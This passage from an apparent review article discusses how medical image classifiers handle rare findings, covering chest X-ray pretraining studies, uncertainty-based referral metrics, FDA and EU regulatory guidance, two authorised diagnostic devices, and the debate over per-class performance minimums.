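The winner's lead could come from its larger network, its choice of descriptions or details of its pretraining. Cool Peace's experiments suggest that further training on PadChest matters less. The team hid some known findings from its model and then tested it on them. Its full training method raised average mAP from 0.319 to 0.339, but only from 0.313 to 0.315 on the group of critical and rare findings.

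### Med-AR

A more controlled comparison came in September 2026 from researchers at the company Qure.ai. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *Med-AR*, compared two ways of learning from reports, using the same design of image network for both. Their baseline, Med-CLIP, learns to match a summary of the image with a summary of the report. In Med-AR, the image network feeds a language model that writes text about the X-ray one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises

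$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log p(t_k \mid x, q, t_{<k}),$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the instruction and $t_k$ the next token. Each mention of a rare finding adds its own terms to this loss, whereas a single summary may lose it. After pretraining on a collection of 1.4 million X-rays, they discarded the language model and trained the image network as a classifier on four datasets separately. Med-AR-2B and Med-AR-8B differ in the size of the discarded language model.

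In this study, the tail is roughly the third of a dataset's findings that have the fewest positive training images. The next table gives the cut-offs and the average precision on tail findings.

| Dataset | Tail means fewer than | Med-CLIP | Med-AR-2B | Med-AR-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 1,106 images | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| CheXpert | 841 images | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.115 |
| PadChest | 2,765 images | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.494 |
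| Qure.ai's own data | 3,667 images | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.164 |

Many of these findings are not rare by other standards. A PadChest finding with 2,000 training images counts as tail here but would be a head class in the 2022 chest X-ray benchmark. Prabhu and colleagues kept only the 29 most frequent of PadChest's 174 labels, which explains the high scores in that row.

Med-AR-8B improved results on the tail classes in all three public datasets, by a relative 40% on MIMIC, but both versions of Med-AR did worse than Med-CLIP on the company's own data. Med-AR's pretraining also included extra supervision, including about 100,000 marked image regions, so the gains may not come from report writing itself. Because Prabhu and colleagues retrained the classifier on each dataset, the results don't show how it would do at a hospital that contributed no training images.

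Their comparison with other pretrained networks is also relevant to the CXR-LT dispute. All the networks used the same type of final classifier. ARK, which learned from expert labels rather than reports, had an average precision of 0.111 on MIMIC's tail, slightly better than Med-CLIP. MedKLIP and BioViL-T, which learned from reports as Med-CLIP did, reached only 0.030 and 0.006. The networks also differ in design and training data, but pretraining on reports doesn't guarantee good results on rare findings.

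### A change of hospital is not an attack

CXR-LT 2026 also tested the submitted models on images that were rescaled, shifted by 10% and sometimes covered with noise. The winner's mAP fell from 0.585 to 0.529 on known findings and from 0.432 to 0.360 on unseen ones.

A classifier can perform well under such changes and at a new hospital and still have no resistance to adversarial attacks. The ordinary network that Mouton and colleagues trained on PathMNIST did well on slides from another clinical centre, but AutoAttack reduced its balanced accuracy to essentially zero.

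### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

A model that can't diagnose a rare disease could still be safe if it detected that the case was unusual and referred it to a doctor. Rezaei, Näppi and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation for detection of long-tailed and unseen conditions* (2023), expecting networks to be less certain about rare classes. Their method runs an image through several randomly altered versions of a network and treats disagreement between their outputs as uncertainty.

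They trained it on retinal photographs to detect glaucoma, then tested whether high uncertainty would identify photographs from a second collection. It did so with an AUROC of 79.4%, compared with 78.1% for a plain ensemble and 68.4% for a single network. The second collection was also for diagnosing glaucoma, so the "unseen" images came from new clinics but did not show a new disease. A referral rule triggered by an unfamiliar camera would refer almost everyone at a new hospital.

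Prabhu and colleagues give newer results, separated by how common the findings are. They measure whether a model's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers. Suppose the model answers only the share $c$ of cases on which it is most confident. Let $R(c)$ be its error rate on those cases, and $R^*(c)$ the error rate if every wrong answer had come last in the order of confidence. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve is

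$$\text{EAURC} = \int_0^1 \big(R(c) - R^*(c)\big)\,dc,$$

and lower is better.

| Dataset | Head: Med-CLIP | Head: Med-AR-2B | Head: Med-AR-8B | Tail: Med-CLIP | Tail: Med-AR-2B | Tail: Med-AR-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.365 | 0.345 | 0.334 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| CheXpert | 0.406 | 0.356 | 0.384 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| PadChest | 0.397 | 0.358 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.153 | 0.107 |
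| Qure.ai's own data | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.022 |

On CheXpert, Med-AR-2B had the lowest average precision of the three models but the best EAURC, so the best classifier is not always the best at assigning lower confidence to its errors than to its correct predictions.

A model with error rate $r$ whose confidence is pure noise has an EAURC of $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is at most 0.368. Med-CLIP's average head scores on CheXpert and PadChest are higher than that, so either its confidence was worse than random on some findings, or Prabhu and colleagues calculated the measure differently.

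The low tail scores don't show that the models are less confident when they miss a rare finding. If 0.5% of X-rays show a finding, a model that always answers "absent" is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and it would have an EAURC of about 0.005 even if its confidence were random. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that X-rays without the finding can dominate this measure. The measure also ignores diseases outside the label list, so a model that confidently and correctly rules out every listed finding on an X-ray with an unlisted disease is counted as making no error.

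A hospital would learn more from the share of missed cases that a referral rule catches for each finding. For example, 50 of 10,000 X-rays might show a rare finding, and a model might miss 25 of them. If the hospital sends the 500 least certain X-rays to a radiologist and they include 20 of the missed cases, the model and radiologist together can find up to 45 of the 50. The 500 referrals would include only about one missed case if the model's uncertainty were unrelated to its mistakes.

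## Evaluation standards proposed for clinical use

The main regulations and reporting guidelines leave it to manufacturers and researchers to set a minimum recall for each disease and a minimum number of rare cases in a test set. Several call for separate results for patient subgroups, and a few mention adversarial attacks.

The most detailed proposed standard is draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025 on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a medical device that contains AI. The FDA had still not finalised it by October 2026, when it made finalising the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Even final guidance is a recommendation, and manufacturers may satisfy the underlying law in another way.

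### The FDA's draft guidance

In draft guidance, the FDA asks for results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment, with a confidence interval on every estimate. It also lists "disease variables" among the usual subgroups. Separate results for each diagnosis would fit under that heading, but the FDA doesn't explicitly ask for them.

If a manufacturer claims a specific level of performance in a subgroup, the study must include enough patients from that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A manufacturer can therefore avoid a large study of a rare disease by making no specific claim about it. It is unclear in the draft whether listing "dermatofibroma" as a possible diagnosis counts as a claim.

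The FDA notes in its advice on labelling that if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may benefit from knowing this when the device suggests that diagnosis. Such a warning helps with false alarms, but a classifier usually fails on a tail class by not suggesting the rare diagnosis, so the doctor has no reason to think of the warning.

The FDA's statistical advice is stricter, and much of the research on long-tailed robustness would not meet it. Test images should generally come from different sites than the development images, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Confidence intervals should account for multiple images from the same patient. The manufacturer should set the success criterion before the study, and a confidence limit has to meet it, because the agency does not generally accept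 a point estimate alone as the main result. DermaMNIST would be unsuitable as the main evidence for a device because its training and test images come from the same two sites and hundreds of the same lesions appear in both sets.

The FDA recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" where the risk justifies it. Its example is smartphone skin analysers, which may be sensitive to rotation, lighting changes and random noise. It doesn't prescribe particular image faults or severities, so a manufacturer could use a benchmark like MedMNIST-C but doesn't have to.

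The draft also describes how a device can look more accurate by rejecting difficult images. If two phone apps use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more hard photographs of acceptable quality as too poor to read, that app will score better without being any better at diagnosis. The FDA therefore recommends reporting how many images the device rejected and recalculating the results as if it had got all of them wrong. This could lower recall a lot for a small class. If an app rejected 5 of 23 dermatofibromas and recognised 14 of the other 18, its recall would be 78% on the accepted images and 61% after recalculation.

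### Security tests and adversarial examples

The FDA's list of threats to AI devices includes "model evasion", in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The agency suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as defences, and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle the possible loss of accuracy.

The tests it lists as a minimum are less demanding. Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed data to see whether it crashes or malfunctions, and penetration testing looks for ways to break into the system. A classifier could pass both and still misclassify every image after a PGD attack, because an attacked image is still a valid file.

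The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version, gives general security advice for the whole system around a device, including hospital networks and update servers. Such security makes it harder for an outsider to insert an altered image, but it doesn't stop the billing fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described. In their scenario, the attacker may be the clinic itself, which is authorised to upload images.

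### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer must report the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

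The article does not specify a perturbation budget, a list of image faults or a minimum accuracy. Other articles call for information on performance in specific groups of people, when appropriate, and for testing against metrics and thresholds that the manufacturer defined in advance. A manufacturer could presumably comply by using an average over all diseases if it could justify that choice.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it moved the starting date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready. Medical devices will then have to comply with both the AI Act and existing device law. However, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus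 on AI* explains that further legislation can limit specific AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, so it is uncertain how much of Article 15 will apply in its present form.

### Good practice principles and reporting guidelines

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in 2025. The principles call for representative data, testing of important subgroups under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. Under the seventh principle, when a person is involved in the decision, the performance of the "Human-AI team" matters more than that of the model alone.

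STARD-AI (2025) is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM, updated in 2024, is one for AI in medical imaging. Under both, researchers should report the intended sample size, the reasoning behind it and the uncertainty of the results. The guidelines cover only what researchers report, so a study with 23 dermatofibromas can comply if the paper includes the reason for that number and the resulting wide interval.

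FUTURE-AI, an international guideline from 2025, makes recommendations for AI tools, such as testing them against the variation in equipment and patients they will meet in practice. Metrics Reloaded (2024) helps researchers choose a suitable measure based on whether the classes are equally important, whether some mix-ups are worse than others, and whether the test set has a realistic mix of cases. It recommends measures for individual classes alongside an overall one.

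| Document | Results by class or subgroup | Minimum number of rare cases | Confidence intervals | Tests with image faults | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Recommended by subgroup | None | Recommended for all estimates | Recommended where risk justifies them | Fuzz and penetration tests; no PGD-type attack |
| EU AI Act (devices from August 2028) | Groups of people, when appropriate | None | Not specified | Resilience required; no set test | Defences required where appropriate; no set test |
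| Good machine learning practice | Important subgroups | None | Sound statistics, no set method | Clinically relevant conditions | General security practice |
| STARD-AI | Covers bias and fairness | None; explain sample size | Recommended | No set test | No set test |
| CLAIM | Covers analysis of failures | None; explain sample size | Recommended, or another measure of uncertainty | Robustness or sensitivity analysis | No set test |
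| FUTURE-AI | Groups of people | None | No set method | Recommended | General security measures |
| Metrics Reloaded | Recommended by class | None | Not its main subject | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

### Proposals from researchers

Wang and colleagues want papers on long-tailed data to report balanced robustness alongside balanced accuracy. Balanced robustness would be a weak condition for approving a device, because it is an average and can hide a class on which the classifier fails completely. A regulator would also have to specify the attack used to measure it.

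Shah and colleagues propose the GF-Score, under which a model passes an audit only if its weakest class scores at least $\tau$, a threshold that depends on the application. They justify this with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off. They don't suggest a value of $\tau$ for medicine or say who should choose it.

A regulator could not adopt this rule as it stands, because a manufacturer could pass just by rescaling the model's probabilities. Shah and colleagues choose the scale by comparing many models, which can't work for a manufacturer submitting one device. The regulator would have to set the scale itself or base the minimum on recall under a specified attack.

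Dong and colleagues, who organised CXR-LT 2026, make a more modest proposal. The model with the highest mAP in their challenge did not have the highest F1, so they concluded that anyone assessing a model for clinical use should consider both ranking metrics, such as mAP, and threshold-based metrics, such as F1. Their own challenge ranked teams by mAP alone. This proposal is the closest to what regulators already want. The FDA lists AUROC together with sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and wants to know how the manufacturer chose each threshold and how the device performs at that threshold.

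### Two authorised devices

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines retinal photographs of adults with diabetes. It reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, but not the stage of the disease. In the main trial it correctly classified 173 of 198 patients with the condition (87.4%) and 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). The 87.4% sensitivity is an average over stages, including the rarer, more severe ones. However, the device only has to refer severe cases to a specialist, which is easier than identifying their stage.

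DermaSensor, authorised in January 2024, provides more information about rare classes. It shines light on a skin lesion and analyses the light that returns, rather than taking a photograph. Like IDx-DR, it gives one of two results, which here are to investigate further or to monitor the lesion. Its main trial covered 1,579 lesions, including 224 cancers, and the results for each type of cancer were public.

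| Cancer | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 88 of 90 | 97.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 84 of 86 | 97.7% |
| Melanoma | 42 of 48 | 87.5% |
| All three | 214 of 224 | 95.5% |

Melanoma, the most dangerous of the three classes, had the fewest cases and the lowest sensitivity. The overall figure of 95.5% does not show this, which is a good reason to publish tables of per-class sensitivity. Because there were only 48 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for melanoma sensitivity is wide, from about 75% to 94%.

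The FDA authorised the device anyway, for doctors who are not dermatologists to use as one piece of evidence when deciding whether to refer a patient. It also required further testing after release, including in demographic groups that had contributed few melanomas to the trials because the disease is uncommon among them. The manufacturer therefore had to collect more rare cases after approval, but did not need a large number beforehand.

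### Who sets the minimum

Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer proposes performance goals and must justify them clinically, for example by citing the medical literature. The FDA then judges whether the goals are good enough, and manufacturers can ask for its opinion before the study starts. The FDA expects a comparison with a doctor, another validated device or standard care, using the same patients. If a device lets a hospital choose among several thresholds, the manufacturer should report the results for each.

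A sensible goal has to reflect how bad each kind of error is. If missing a disease is $k$ times as bad as a needless referral, a doctor should refer whenever the probability of disease is above

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 28$, the threshold is 3.4%. Decision curve analysis, which the FDA lists among the methods for evaluating risk scores, compares devices over a range of such thresholds. Metrics Reloaded similarly recommends giving more weight to worse errors.

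In its trial, DermaSensor correctly cleared about 280 of the 1,355 harmless lesions (a specificity of 20.7%) but missed 10 cancers. Relying on the device alone, instead of referring every patient, would have avoided 28 needless referrals for each missed cancer. That would be the better policy only if a missed cancer were less than 28 times as bad as a needless referral. If only the missed melanomas mattered, the figure would be 47.

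Many dermatologists would probably reject that trade for melanoma, but few doctors refer every suspicious lesion, and they don't rely on the device alone. In a companion study, 108 doctors missed 18% of cancers without the device's result and 9% with it. Setting a minimum for the model alone could therefore lead to the opposite decision from setting one for the doctor using it. The FDA says that studies comparing doctors with and without the device usually provide the main evidence for imaging tools that assist with a decision. These studies are even harder to carry out for rare diseases, because several doctors have to read each of the few available cases.

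### When a class has too few cases

Manufacturers can respond to a lack of cases by narrowing a device's intended use. The FDA notes that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group and limit its approved use. IDx-DR, for example, is not for pregnant patients or people who have had certain eye treatments.

Excluding a group of patients on a classifier's label works if a doctor can recognise them beforehand, but not if the group is defined by a rare diagnosis, because nobody knows that a patient has it until after the examination. If a label said that a skin classifier was not for dermatofibromas, patients with dermatofibromas would still come in, and the classifier would give them some other diagnosis.

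Combining rare diseases into a single "refer" answer avoids this problem, and both authorised devices do something similar. A skin classifier with such an answer would not have to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, and confusing the two would be harmless as long as both patients saw a specialist. The manufacturer would still need to test the rare diseases separately, since a high sensitivity for the combined group could come entirely from the more common diseases in it. Referring the cases the classifier is least certain about could also help, if testing shows that they include the rare cases it misses.

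Warning users about a weakness is the easiest response, but the FDA says that disclosing a significant risk for part of the intended population may not adequately control that risk.

### Monitoring after release

A device in use at many hospitals will eventually process more rare cases than any trial could include. The FDA wants monitoring plans to look for changes in performance and their likely causes, such as a different mix of patients, a different disease frequency or corrupted input data.

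Whether a manufacturer has to submit a monitoring plan depends on the route to market. Most AI devices in the United States take the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a plan for these devices unless the rules for that type of device require one. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions with or without a plan, but a missed rare disease may never appear in those reports if nobody connects the late diagnosis with the device.

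Random checks are a poor way to monitor a rare class. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 50 of them (0.1%) show a particular finding. If radiologists review a random 1% of the device's results, they will see about one such case every two years. They would find many more by starting from confirmed diagnoses in pathology and discharge records, and ten hospitals of this size could supply up to 500 cases a year. This method would still miss patients who were never diagnosed, so the measured recall would probably be too high.

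Manufacturers can use the new cases to retrain the model. A significant change may normally need a new application, but the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets them seek approval for planned changes in advance. A plan could allow retraining once a certain number of confirmed cases of a tail class is available. It would also need to protect recall on the common classes.

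The FDA may rely more on monitoring in future, at least for devices that use generative AI. It issued a discussion paper on these devices in August (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including doctors' reviews of sampled results. If those samples were random, they would miss most failures on rare diseases for the reason above.

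### The case against strict minimums for every class

A strict rule could keep a good device off the market by chance if the test set is small. Suppose a regulator required the lower 95% confidence limit for recall to be at least 80% in every class. If the test set had 23 dermatofibromas, identifying 22 of them would give a lower limit of 79%, so the classifier would have to identify all 23. A classifier with a true recall of 95% would do that only 31% of the time.

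More cases would help, but a device also becomes less likely to pass on every class as the number of classes grows. If it had a 90% chance of passing on each class, and the results were independent, it would have a 48% chance of passing on all of seven classes and about a 4% chance of passing on all of 30. The manufacturer could run a much larger study, but for a finding present in one X-ray in 1,000, collecting 385 cases would mean searching about 385,000 X-rays. Meanwhile, patients with common diseases would go without a tool that might already help them.

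DermaSensor would have failed the 80% rule on melanoma, although doctors using it missed fewer cancers. An absolute minimum doesn't account for how well doctors do without the device, and doctors miss rare diseases too. It could also encourage manufacturers to remove difficult diseases from the device's list of possible answers. The device would then pass but give patients with those diseases a confident wrong answer.

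The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, among others, and was commenting on generative AI rather than on minimums for each class. It also concedes that rules can be poorly calibrated "in either direction".

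Supporters of minimums can answer that manufacturers would otherwise have little reason to collect rare cases, and that monitoring after release exposes the first patients to the risk. This argument is most convincing for diseases like melanoma, where a missed case can be fatal and there are enough cases for a proper test. For dermatofibroma, which is harmless, a published recall with its confidence interval seems sufficient. Standards are hardest to set for diseases that are both dangerous and too rare to test. For these, a regulator could require the device to refer doubtful images and the manufacturer to pool confirmed cases from many hospitals, without treating a score on a handful of images as proof that the device is safe.
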